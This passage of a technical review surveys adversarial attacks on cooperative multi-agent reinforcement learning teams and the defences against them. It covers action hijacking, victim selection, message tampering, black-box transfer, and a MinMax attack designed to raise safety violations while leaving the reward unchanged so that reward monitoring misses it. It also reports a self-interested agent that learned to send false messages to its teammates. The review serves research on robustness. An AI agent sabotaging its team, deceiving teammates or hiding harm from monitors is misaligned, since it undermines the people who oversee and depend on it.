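| 1 of 5 | 97.5 | 97.1 (10%) | 91.1 (10%) | 50.8 (22%) | about 0.5 (10%) |
| 1 of 9, the strongest unit | 99.5 | 96.8 (10%) | 94.7 (10%) | 45.7 (9%) | at most 0.1 (9%) |
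| 1 of 25 | 98.4 | 83.7 (70%) | 73.8 (70%) | not tested | 68 to 71 (65–79%) |
| 5 of 25 | 98.4 | 96.5 (7%) | 89.4 (7%) | 42.8 (9–14%) | 16 to 19 (6–7%) |

The second row uses the same kind of team as Lin and colleagues used. The team does very badly when one unit acts randomly all the time, but almost as well as usual when the unit does so on only a tenth of the steps. The learned attack, on the same share of steps, still makes the team lose nearly every game, which a missing teammate cannot explain. However, the attacked games on this map lasted about 119 steps in every run, compared with 57 under the preference-gap attack, which suggests that the team often ran out of time instead of dying.

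In the team of 25, attacking one agent did limited damage even when the adversary altered most of that agent's actions. The adversary did hardly better than an attack that forced the agent's lowest-Q action at every step, which left the team winning 71.8 per cent of games. Spreading the attack over five agents was far more effective and required fewer altered actions, about 19 per game in total compared with 30 to 45 for a single agent.

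Which agents are compromised can also matter more than how many. The team of nine lost almost every game when the adversary altered four actions of its strongest unit, a Colossus. It still won about half of its games when the adversary instead altered about 15 actions of each of two weaker units.

Hu and Zhang also explain that forcing the action with the lowest Q-value can be a mistake, because a Q-value estimates the return if the team plays well afterwards. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 50, 49 and 48, and the second leads to a position where one more forced error ends in a return of −100. An adversary with two attacks should force the second action, although the third has a lower Q-value. The learned attack can find such sequences because it is trained on what actually happens after it forces an action.

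### Attacking the teammates who come to help

When one unit is in trouble, the others can compensate by healing it or moving to guard it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that strikes one agent and then the ones likely to help it. The adversary controls actions and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one agent at random and forces the action that gives the lowest $Q^{tot}$.
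2. It calculates how much $Q^{tot}$ fell, then simulates a single learning step in which the other agents adjust their Q-values to make up the loss.
3. It selects the agents whose action preferences would change the most.
4. It forces those agents to take bad actions for the next three steps.

The adversary decides when to start its attack using a transformer, which forecasts the total fall in $Q^{tot}$ if the attack starts now or at each of the next 19 steps. The larger the forecast fall for starting now compared with starting later, the more likely the adversary is to attack.

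The simulated learning step finds helpers only indirectly, since the real team has stopped learning. It shows which agents would change with further training, and these may not be the ones that respond in the next second of the battle. Still, on the two maps where Lee and colleagues compared the methods, attacking the agents it picked did more damage than attacking the nearest teammates. In a QMIX team, the action with the lowest $Q^{tot}$ also has the agent's own lowest Q-value, so Hu and Zhang's warning about choosing that action applies here too.

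Lee and colleagues also used the attack for defence. Their method, WALL, continues a team's training while the Wolfpack adversary interferes. The table gives average win percentages over six StarCraft maps. EGA, an earlier attack, combines several adversaries that each attack one agent at a time.

| How the team trained | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
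| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Against EGA | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Wolfpack did about twice as much damage as EGA against ordinary teams, partly because it alters more actions. With three helpers, one Wolfpack attack over four time steps alters ten actions, whereas a single-agent attack of the same length alters four. The choice of targets and times also matters, since Lee and colleagues did less damage when they attacked random helpers at random times. The effect depended heavily on the map. Under Wolfpack attack, ordinary teams won only 11 per cent of games in a battle of eight marines against eight, but 84 per cent with a team of three, where the adversary has at most two helpers to attack. EGA was the stronger attack on that map.

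WALL provides the best answer to the missing-teammate objection. The retrained teams won 93 per cent of their games even though the adversary still controlled several units for several steps. Most of the original damage was therefore avoidable, and occurred because the team had never learned to cover for its members. In one recorded battle, the other units protected the ones under attack.

WALL did not make the teams worse at ordinary play, unlike most of the retraining described for two-player games. It also protected them against random attacks and EGA better than training on those attacks did. But Lee and colleagues trained their adversaries separately from the teams they tested, so they did not test a finished WALL team against a new adversary trained to beat it. Attackers had broken the defences of Go programs that way.

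Adversarial minority influence, an attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, also works through the healthy agents. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as using one agent's influence over the others to provoke harmful responses. The adversary has to control that agent directly. Because the controlled agent does harm through its teammates' responses, ignoring it might be a partial remedy. This would not help against the Wolfpack attack, which takes over the teammates themselves.

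### Choosing whom to attack

Lin and colleagues fixed the compromised agents in advance, as did Hu and Zhang. Hu and Zhang left choosing them to future work because it makes the attack a much harder optimisation problem. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 agents out of 100, and testing even one group properly would mean training an adversary for it, since the damage depends on what the adversary learns to do with those agents.

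*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the problem into an upper level that selects the most vulnerable agents and a lower level that learns a harmful policy for them. To keep this manageable in large teams, the method uses a mean-field approximation, in which each agent responds to the team's overall distribution of states and actions rather than to every other agent individually. This should work best when no single agent matters much. In a team like the one with the Colossus, averaging could hide the member the adversary wants to find.

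*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) attacks only one agent at a time, but reselects the most important one as the situation changes. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies adversaries without access to the policies, and compares selecting victims by rule with selecting them at random. With the same kind of perturbation, selecting by rule lowered performance by a further 11.5 per cent in a foraging game and by about 6 per cent in a warehouse simulation and StarCraft. The paper's main attack remained strong as long as it reached at least half of the team.

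Attacking some agents may also use more of an attacker's budget than attacking others. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider several attackers, each with its own budget. The amount an attack uses depends on both the attacker and the victim. They solve the problem exactly by working backwards from the last step, as in the recursion for $W_k$. The state must include every victim's true position, the position it believes it is in, and each attacker's remaining budget. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of victims.

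Their test has two victims, two attackers, three locations on a circle and five time steps. With budgets that had to last the whole game, the best attack reduced the victims' total reward to 51 per cent of its normal level, and random attacks reduced it to about 84 per cent. With small budgets that refilled at every step, the figures were 28 and 54 per cent. In the first case, one attacker had a budget of 10 and used 1 per attack, so it could attack both victims at all five steps. The budget limit may therefore have mattered less than the choice of false positions. The victims in this model also pursue their own rewards, but the adversary's calculation would be the same for a team that shares the total.

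Other studies choose victims at random. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) draws a new set of $m$ victims at every time step and alters both their observations and their actions. The adversary first searches for false observations that lead to bad actions, then changes those actions further, within a second size limit. The two changes add up, so if a false observation can shift a steering command by 0.3 and the adversary may then alter the command by 0.1, the total shift can reach 0.4.

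Both searches in SAJA look for changes that lower the critic's estimate of the team's return and move the actions far from the original ones. The second goal is included because critics' estimates are often wrong for unusual actions, a problem Lin and colleagues also had with $Q^{tot}$. In simulated chases with three or six pursuers, the combined attack lowered rewards more than either half alone, and it got past defences designed for only one half. The comparison also included random changes to observations and actions, which shows whether the gradient search is more effective than noise.

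### Raising the safety cost without lowering the reward

The attacks described so far try to make the team fail at its task. A team may also have safety limits, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, training maximises the shared reward while keeping each agent's expected total of a separate safety cost below a threshold. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack that tries to raise this safety cost while leaving the reward at or above its normal level, so that someone who monitors only the reward notices nothing.

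The MinMax attack has full access to the networks and adds perturbations of at most $\varepsilon$ to the observations of $m$ randomly chosen agents. It must account for two ways agents affect one another. Suppose three robots push a crate down a narrow aisle. Each can push it one unit left, one unit right or straight ahead, and the safety cost is the size of the total sideways push. The adversary has compromised two of the robots.

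If the adversary chooses the two compromised robots' actions separately, assuming each time that every other robot pushes straight, left and right seem equally harmful for each robot. It may then pick left for one and right for the other, and the two pushes cancel. If it chooses the actions jointly, it makes both robots push the same way, for a cost of 2. The healthy robot can then push back, but this reduces the cost only to 1. If the adversary had compromised just one robot, a healthy one could have cancelled its push completely.

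MinMax therefore chooses the compromised agents' target actions $\mathbf a_M$ together, and against the best available correction by the healthy agents:

$$\mathbf a_M^\star=\arg\max_{\mathbf a_M}\;\min_{\nu}\;Q\big(s,\mathbf a_M,\{a^j+\nu^j\}_{j\notin M}\big),\qquad \|\nu^j\|_2\le\alpha\sigma^j.$$

Here $Q$ is one of the team's critics, $a^j$ is a healthy agent's normal action, and $\nu^j$ is its correction. The correction is at most $\alpha$ times $\sigma^j$, the normal spread of that agent's actions. Including the correction can change the adversary's choice. If one pair of actions lowers the team's return by 3 without a correction and by 0 with one, and another pair lowers it by 2 without a correction and by 1 with one, the second pair is better for the adversary.

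The adversary alternates between taking ten gradient steps to find a good correction and taking one step to improve the target actions, and repeats this five times. It then takes ten more steps to adjust the observations so that the compromised agents' actions are close to the targets.

The safety limit is the reason to expect corrections. If the team is exactly at its limit and the compromised agents raise the cost slightly, healthy agents that still obey the limit have to lower it by the same amount. This assumes that they can affect the cost and that they choose new actions in response. But a trained team has fixed policies, so its healthy members can react only once the sabotage has changed what they observe. The correction in the formula is therefore a model of their behaviour. In a simulated road intersection, it predicted the direction of their next changes better than assuming no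 correction did.

In the main test, six agents control two simulated robotic hands that turn objects. Each step in which one particular finger bends too far adds 1 to the safety cost. The attack has two versions, and the table covers the one that uses the safety-cost critic, with $\varepsilon=0.06$. The table lists the average cost per episode for teams trained by four methods.

| Training method | No attack | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | Random noise, $m=3$ |
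|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 |

The clearest result is for MAPPO-Lag. Compromising three agents raised its safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while its reward was 626.6, compared with 618.7 without an attack. Random noise caused no violations, so in this case the damage came from the adversary's choices.

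For HASAC-Lag and MACPO, random noise of the same size raised the cost as much as the MinMax attack did. The attack was better concealed, however, because it did not lower the reward, while noise lowered it by 5 to 8 per cent. Both teams often violated the safety rule even without an attack, so they may have been easier to disturb.

Much of the effect on MAPPO-Lag also came from following the safety-cost critic. An earlier attack that does this, without target actions or corrections, reached 18.6. MinMax's estimated advantage over it is 2.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.57. An experiment designed to isolate the effect of choosing actions jointly used only one compromised agent, so there was no joint choice to test. The improvement it found must have come from choosing a target action before computing the perturbation.

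A defender who measured the safety cost would easily notice the attack, because it raises that cost from 0 to 21.4. A team trained this way already has a definition of the cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends monitoring the observed cost and comparing it with the critic's prediction.

### How the damage grows with the number of compromised agents

The same paper proves an upper limit on the extra safety cost from one attacked step:

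$$\Delta_1\le 2m^2\varepsilon L\,c\,\Big(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

$L$ measures how strongly an agent's action probabilities can respond to a change in its observation, $c$ scales how much one agent's action can affect the expected cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from $s$. The limit is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to the square of $m$, so the paper suggests that compromising more agents may be more dangerous than making larger perturbations.

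The square arises because the proof multiplies two quantities that each grow with $m$. The joint action probabilities of $m$ agents can shift by at most $mL\varepsilon$, and changing all their actions can alter the expected cost by at most $m$ times one agent's influence. But the same assumptions give a tighter limit if the agents' policies change one at a time. Each change shifts one agent's probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ and so adds at most $L\varepsilon$ times one agent's influence. Adding up $m$ such changes gives

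$$\Delta_1\le m\,\varepsilon L\,c\,\Big(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

which grows only in proportion to $m$. For three agents it is six times smaller than the published limit.

The measurements fit the tighter limit better. If damage grew with the square of $m$, three compromised agents would do nine times as much damage as one. In the table above, they did 1.6 to 3.2 times as much. Agents can still be more dangerous together than separately, as the two robots with the crate are, but the proof's assumptions limit how much more damage they can do together in a single step.

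If an attack lasts $K$ steps and then stops, the total extra cost is at most the one-step bound at the most dangerous state times $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$, the same factor as in the single-victim bound. For short attacks, the published bound grows roughly as $Km^2\varepsilon$ and the tighter one as $Km\varepsilon$. No experiment in the paper tests the bound for finite attacks. Like the single-victim bound, it does not cover agents with memory, such as the StarCraft units that Lin and colleagues attacked.

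## Altering the messages that agents send each other

Agents on a team often exchange messages because each sees only part of the environment. They can send their raw observations, but this uses a lot of bandwidth. In learned communication, training determines what the agents send as well as how they act. RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning) treats messages as a second kind of action, so at each time step an agent's Q-network picks both a move and one message from a small fixed set. The message reaches the other agents before the next step. In CommNet, agents exchange lists of real numbers over several rounds within one time step, so a message in the second round can depend on those from the first.

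A lone agent acts on its own observations. An agent in a communicating team of $N$ also acts on up to $N-1$ messages, so an adversary can mislead it without touching its sensors. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that the apparent sender of a false message keeps behaving normally, which makes the source hard to find. (This is the group behind PA-AD.)

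An adversary can change a genuine message in transit or inject a false one. Encryption can protect messages in transit, but it does not help if the adversary has taken over an agent and alters its messages before they are sent. A broadcast attack sends the same altered message to every teammate, while a single-victim attack alters only the copies that one agent receives. Targeting one agent lets the adversary tailor the change to that agent's network, but the attack then affects the rest of the team only through what the victim does.

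### Early message attacks

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that harmful messages can arise without anyone intending an attack. They trained six agents to explore a grid, rewarding an agent for each cell that no agent had visited before. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one that learned to maximise only its own reward while the other five stayed fixed. Its return reached 104, while its teammates averaged 46, compared with 67 in the original team. When the self-interested agent could not send messages, it earned only 46 and its teammates earned 59.

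To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct the sender's observation from them. The reconstructed maps matched the true ones for cooperative agents but showed false coverage for the self-interested agent. Being able to send messages made no difference in a version of the task where the agents did not compete for cells, so competition seems to have caused the false messages. After the teammates trained further alongside the self-interested agent, their return recovered to 61 and the self-interested agent's return dropped to 33.

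Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied object detection rather than reinforcement learning. In one test, self-driving vehicles shared the intermediate outputs of their networks, and a white-box attacker changed each number in one vehicle's message by at most 0.1. The detection score dropped from 82 to 8 out of 100 with two vehicles, but only from 93 to 76 with six, because the genuine messages diluted the false one. With four vehicles, combining the messages by their median instead of their mean raised the score under attack from 52 to 68, but lowered the score without an attack by 3 points.

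Attacks computed on a separately trained network barely worked. Two networks trained for the same task can encode the same information differently, for example with the channels in a different order. The attacker first had to intercept real messages and train its own network to produce similar ones, and even then the attack lowered the two-vehicle score only to 72.

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, used reinforcement learning to attack teams that had learned to communicate. Their adversary adds a perturbation to every message that one agent sends. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty for large perturbations. In a chase with three predators that communicated through CommNet, perturbations from an untrained adversary had no obvious effect, but a trained adversary cut the team's return by 40 per cent. In a version that penalised failed catches,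 the cut was 33 per cent.

Xue and colleagues then built a filter in which one network flags suspicious messages and another reconstructs them. The filter restored most of the lost return. But when they froze the filter and trained the adversary against it, the return dropped again, by about 30 per cent in the first version and 20 per cent in the second. Training a population of filters against a population of adversaries produced a modestly better defence, with an expected return of 41.8 instead of 40.7 in the first version and 35.4 instead of 31.9 in the second.

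### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

These attacks fix in advance which messages the adversary alters, and the attack by Xue and colleagues requires a new adversary for each team. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen and colleagues, uses the victims' gradients to choose which messages to alter, so no adversary has to learn by trial and error. The adversary has white-box access to agents trained by Q-learning. At each attacked step, it selects one victim and alters $k$ of the messages that victim receives, moving each by a distance of at most 1.

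The adversary first needs a loss to increase. Let $p(a)$ be the softmax of the victim's Q-values, $a^*$ its best action and $a^-$ its worst. The three options are

$$L_u=-\log p(a^*),\qquad L_m=\log p(a^-),\qquad L_w=\sum_a w(a)\log p(a),$$

where $w(a)$ is the amount by which $Q(a)$ falls short of the best Q-value, divided by the sum of these shortfalls over all actions. The paper's printed formula for $L_m$ has the largest shortfall in place of the worst action's Q-value, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.

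Suppose a predator's Q-values are 2.0 for north, 1.9 for staying put, 0.4 for south and 0 for west. The untargeted loss $L_u$ only makes north less likely, so the predator may stay put, which has a Q-value only 0.1 lower. The maximum loss $L_m$ pushes the predator towards west, which has a Q-value 2.0 lower than north but may be hard to achieve. The weighted loss $L_w$ gives west a weight of 0.54, south 0.43 and staying put 0.03, so the attack also makes progress if the predator becomes more likely to choose south.

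The gradient of the chosen loss then shows how strongly each message affects it. The score of the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ is the sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives:

$$P(i,j)=\sum_d\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j\to i,d}}\right|,$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in the message. The adversary uses the scores as follows:

1. For each agent, it selects the $k$ received messages with the highest scores.
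2. It adds up those $k$ scores and picks the agent with the highest total as the victim.
3. It attacks if the victim's total exceeds a threshold $\phi$, and otherwise waits.
4. If it attacks, it alters the selected messages with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

Suppose the predator receives three messages of two numbers each, and the adversary may alter two of them. The gradients below are invented.

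| Message from | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| B | (−0.9, 0.4) | 1.3 |
| C | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.8 |

The adversary selects B and C, with a total of 2.1. If the totals for the other agents are 1.5 and 0.7, this predator is the victim. The adversary waits if $\phi=2.5$ but attacks now if $\phi=2$. In the attack, it lowers the first number in B's message, raises the second, and raises both numbers in C's.

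The score adds up the absolute values of the gradient, but the attack limits the straight-line distance a message may move. Under that limit, the most that a small change can raise the loss is proportional to the gradient's length. A gradient of (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.0 and has length 0.71, while a gradient of (0.8, 0) scores 0.8 and has length 0.8. The second message is therefore the better target, despite its lower score. Using the length as the score would remove this mismatch.

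### Where the method helped and where it failed

Standen and colleagues tested five environments:

- a navigation game in which three agents look for a location;
- two predator–prey games with three predators, one on a grid and one that also allows diagonal moves;
- a small traffic junction with up to five cars and a large one with up to twenty.

The teams either shared their observations or used RIAL, and the adversary attacked about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the steps. There were thirty scenarios in total. The comparison attacks used single-agent threshold rules to choose the victim and when to attack, picked messages at random and used the untargeted loss.

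Standen and colleagues report that their full method had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where its average improvement was 42 per cent. The table gives the team's reward when agents shared observations. Each entry is for either the better of the method's two versions (maximum and weighted loss) or the best of the earlier rules.

| Environment | No attack | Full method, 50% of steps | Best earlier rule, 50% | Full method, 75% | Best earlier rule, 75% |
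|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Predator–prey, grid | 42.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| Predator–prey, diagonal | 35.6 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Small junction | −1.3 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −18.3 | −16.6 |
| Large junction | −28 | −218 | −189 | −190 | −261 |

Most of the differences are small. The full method's worst result came at the large junction, where attacking 75 per cent of the steps did less damage than attacking 50 per cent. The preference gap did far more damage there. In navigation, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2, presumably because the actions that the victims rated lowest were not always harmful.

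The results from the large junction also show that changing a victim's action can do little harm. Attacks timed by the max-min ratio changed the action at every attacked step, but collisions rose only from 0.14 to about 0.17 per episode. At a 50 per cent attack rate, attacks timed by the preference gap changed the action slightly less often but caused 15 collisions.

The choice of loss had a similar effect there. The gradient method lowered the reward only to about −31 with the untargeted loss $L_u$, compared with −152 to −218 with the maximum loss $L_m$. The timing of the attacks probably explains the difference. A car has two actions, stop and go. If $g$ is the gap between their Q-values, the gradient of $L_u$ is proportional to the probability of the worse action, $p(a^-)=1/(1+e^g)$, while that of $L_m$ is proportional to the probability of the better one, $p(a^*)$. When $g$ rises from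 0.1 to 5, $p(a^-)$ falls from 0.48 to 0.007 and $p(a^*)$ rises from 0.52 to 0.99. If the messages affect the gap equally in both cases, the untargeted score is therefore highest when the choice of action hardly matters, so an adversary that uses it attacks when it can do little harm.

No loss was best everywhere. The weighted loss did the most damage in the diagonal chase, but the untargeted loss did slightly more than the others in the grid version. Ranking the messages worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30 scenarios, many of them near ties. In a team of three, each agent receives only two messages, so the choice of message can make little difference.

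The attacks did much less damage to RIAL teams. At the large junction, the full method changed the victim's action in at most 2 per cent of attacked steps, compared with 99 per cent when the cars shared observations. The method worked most clearly in the diagonal chase, where the maximum loss lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7, while the earlier rules had no significant effect.

A simple defence suggested by Standen and colleagues might stop even that. It replaces each received message with the nearest valid one. RIAL's messages in these experiments were pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two valid messages were at least 2 apart. The adversary could move a message by at most 1, so the defence would undo every smaller perturbation, and a perturbation of exactly 1 could at most produce a tie between valid messages. The adversary would then have to substitute one valid message for another.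 Standen and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

### Taking a vote over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues offer a defence with a guarantee, which they call the ablated message ensemble. It relies on several teammates having overlapping information, so that different subsets of genuine messages usually suggest similar actions. It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent receives a random subset of $k$ messages at each step and learns to act on those. There is no attack at this stage.
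2. After training, the agent computes an action for every possible subset of $k$ messages.
3. If the actions are discrete, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each component.

The adversary may change up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages in any way it likes, with no limit $\varepsilon$, but $C$ must be less than half of $N-1$. This condition alone is enough only for continuous actions with $k=1$. In general, a subset is clean only if all its messages are clean, so the continuous guarantee requires

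$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With nine agents, each receives eight messages. If two are false and $k=2$, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean, which is just enough for a majority. If three are false, only 10 pairs are clean, so the agent would have to use single messages, five of which are clean. A smaller $k$ tolerates more false messages but gives the agent less information for each decision.

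For discrete actions, the guarantee needs a further condition, because the clean votes may split. Suppose that 8 of the 15 clean pairs vote for left and 7 for right. The 13 pairs with a false message could all vote for driving into a wall, and that action would win. The guarantee therefore holds only if the winning action has more votes than the number of pairs that could contain a false message, which here means at least 14 votes. The agent can check this at every step if it knows the largest possible $C$.

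When the conditions hold at every step, the agent always takes a discrete action that some clean subset supports. Its return is then at least the lowest that the trained policy could get from randomly chosen clean subsets, which may itself be poor. For continuous actions, each component of the chosen action lies within the range that clean subsets suggest, and the loss of value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

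Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are the largest differences in reward and in next-state probabilities between actions within that range, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute state value. This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}=10$ and both differences equal to 0.01, it allows a loss of 10.9.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence with $k=2$ on two tasks, one with nine agents gathering food and one with ten agents managing inventories. Their strongest adversary learned which false messages would lower one victim's reward the most. Undefended agents sometimes did worse under this attack than agents that never communicated, and training against learned adversaries did not help. The ensemble's reward stayed close to its normal level with one or two false messages. It still did better than the other methods with three, which the guarantee for $k=2$ does not cover.

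The vote can also suppress true information, because a lone true warning looks much like a lone false one. If only one teammate has seen a danger, its warning appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 may outvote it. Small teams get no protection, because an agent that receives only two messages cannot tolerate a false one, so the guarantee does not apply to the three-agent games of Standen and colleagues.

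### Training a team to rely on more channels

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, change how the team communicates instead of checking each message. (They are a different group from the one that developed SUB-PLAY.) They studied T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with, and found that a few channels carried most of the communication. With T2MAC, 30 per cent of the channels carried nearly 70 per cent of it.

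DMAC trains an adversary that decides at each step which communication channels between agents to cut. For a team of nine, that means 36 decisions per step, one for each pair of agents. The adversary is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for making fewer cuts, which encourages it to find the channels the team depends on most. The team's communication policy then trains with those channels cut, so it has to find alternatives.

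The table gives the percentage of battles won by a StarCraft team of nine using T2MAC. The message filter is the one that Xue and colleagues trained against a population of adversaries.

| Defence | No attack | Random false messages | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 32.1 | 27.8 |
| Message filter | 80.9 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Message ensemble | 82.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DMAC | 83.7 | 69.9 | 60.4 |

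The team also used its channels more evenly, with the standard deviation of use per channel falling from 14.0 to 9.0 while average use hardly changed. DMAC had the highest win rates in the other three environments too, both with and without attacks.

DMAC prepares a team for missing messages, but the attacks in the table send false ones. DMAC may still work against them because random messages harmed the undefended team almost as much as learned messages did. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from losing useful information, and a team that has learned to manage without any one channel is harmed less.

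The ensemble's low win rates do not contradict its guarantee. The attacks may have altered more messages than the ensemble can tolerate, but Ma and colleagues do not state how many were altered. Agents that choose whom to communicate with may also receive too few messages for a useful vote. DMAC has no guarantee. Spreading communication more evenly should increase the number of channels an adversary would have to corrupt to defeat it, but the results do not show what that number is.

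*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) criticises filters and similar defences for adding communication stages, which make training and deployment more resource-intensive. It proposes replacing learned numerical messages with readable symbols, each encoded as a very long vector. This encoding can tolerate many small errors because a damaged vector usually remains closer to the original than to any other symbol's vector. This should help against small perturbations in transit, but it doesn't stop an adversary that controls a sender from correctly encoding a false report.

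## Attacking with limited data about the victim

Standen and colleagues chose which messages to alter by computing gradients through the victims' networks. An outside attacker would rarely have those networks. It might instead have a copy of the victim that it can run but not inspect, a log of past episodes, or no information. The table orders these levels of access from most knowledge to least.

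| What the adversary has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The victim's parameters | Compute the gradient of any loss |
| Queries: the victim's response to inputs or situations the adversary chooses | Find harmful inputs or behaviour by trial and error |
| The training environment | Train its own policy for the same task and compute perturbations on that |
| Recorded observations, with the victim's actions, its rewards or both | Train a proxy model to predict the actions or rewards |
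| Recorded observations only | Train a proxy model to predict other observations |
| Nothing | Add noise or a fixed pattern |

The order is only approximate. An adversary with the environment but no recordings can train indefinitely but never sees how the victim behaves, while one with only recordings knows the victim's habits but cannot test attacks.

Several attacks described earlier depend on queries. Qu and colleagues submitted altered frames to the victim, and adversarial policies require play against the victim but not access to its parameters. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) assumes access to the environment and to a working copy of the victim or a substitute for it. Its adversary learns to change the victim's actions to lead it to a goal the adversary has chosen.

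Such practice can take millions of steps. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by having the adversary learn a model of the environment and practise partly inside it. One network estimates the victim's return under attack, another generates the altered images, and the two train alternately. On Atari games and MuJoCo robots, the attack greatly reduced the victim's reward with far fewer steps in the real environment than earlier attacks needed.

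### Why a copy of the victim is hard to make

An adversary can attack an image classifier without knowing its parameters by collecting pictures, labelling them with the classifier, and training a second classifier on those labels. Perturbations computed on the second classifier often fool the first. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) explains why this is harder with a policy. Unlike a classifier's labels, a policy's actions affect its next observations, so the adversary cannot gather realistic observations without access to the environment or to a policy already running in it. The adversary may also have to intercept the observations, actions and rewards separately.

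"Black-box" can mean very different things in this field. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that earlier black-box adversaries had access to the victim's training environment, and some also knew its network design or training algorithm. This is like giving an adversary in image classification the original training data.

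### Transfer between separately trained policies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether single-step perturbations computed on one policy transfer to another. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting parameters and kept up to three of the best.

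The attack was weaker than a white-box attack when both policies were trained with the same algorithm, and weaker still when the algorithms differed. Even then, it lowered the score considerably in most games, especially with larger perturbations. Both tests assume that the adversary has access to the environment. Huang and colleagues also used the same network design throughout, so they did not measure how much weaker the attack becomes when the adversary guesses the design wrongly.

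In most cases, perturbations that changed a few pixels by a large amount worked almost as well when transferred between algorithms. A possible reason comes from one Pong example, in which the best such change draws a false ball below the real one. Any policy that has learned to follow the ball is likely to react to it. Faint changes spread over the whole frame probably depend more on the details of one network.

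A short calculation shows what transfer requires. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss and $g'$ the gradient of the proxy's loss, both with respect to the observation. The adversary adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g')$. If $q$ is the share of $\sum_i|g_i|$ that comes from components where $g$ and $g'$ have the same sign, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

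A white-box attack has $q=1$, and random noise has $q$ close to one half. A proxy with $q=0.6$ achieves only 20 per cent of the white-box effect, but much more than noise does. To match the white-box attack, it would need a perturbation five times as large, assuming the approximation still holds at that size.

According to He and colleagues, transfer often fails because the substitute's gradients may not match the way the victim makes decisions, and because the perturbation may fit the substitute too closely. Such overfitting would explain a result that surprised Inkawhich and colleagues. Taking several gradient steps usually strengthens a white-box attack, but it brought little or no improvement over a single step when they computed the perturbation on another model. Not every iterated method seems to have this problem, because an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method transferred reliably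 in the tests by He and colleagues.

### Snooping on the victim's signals

Inkawhich and colleagues removed the adversary's access to the environment. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which runs the policy and sends actions back on a separate channel. An eavesdropper might intercept one channel but not the other. The adversary can read and alter the observations in every version of the attack, but which other signals it can read varies.

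| Other signals the adversary reads | Proxy model | What the proxy predicts | Strength compared with a policy retrained in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Imitator | The victim's action | About equal in all four games |
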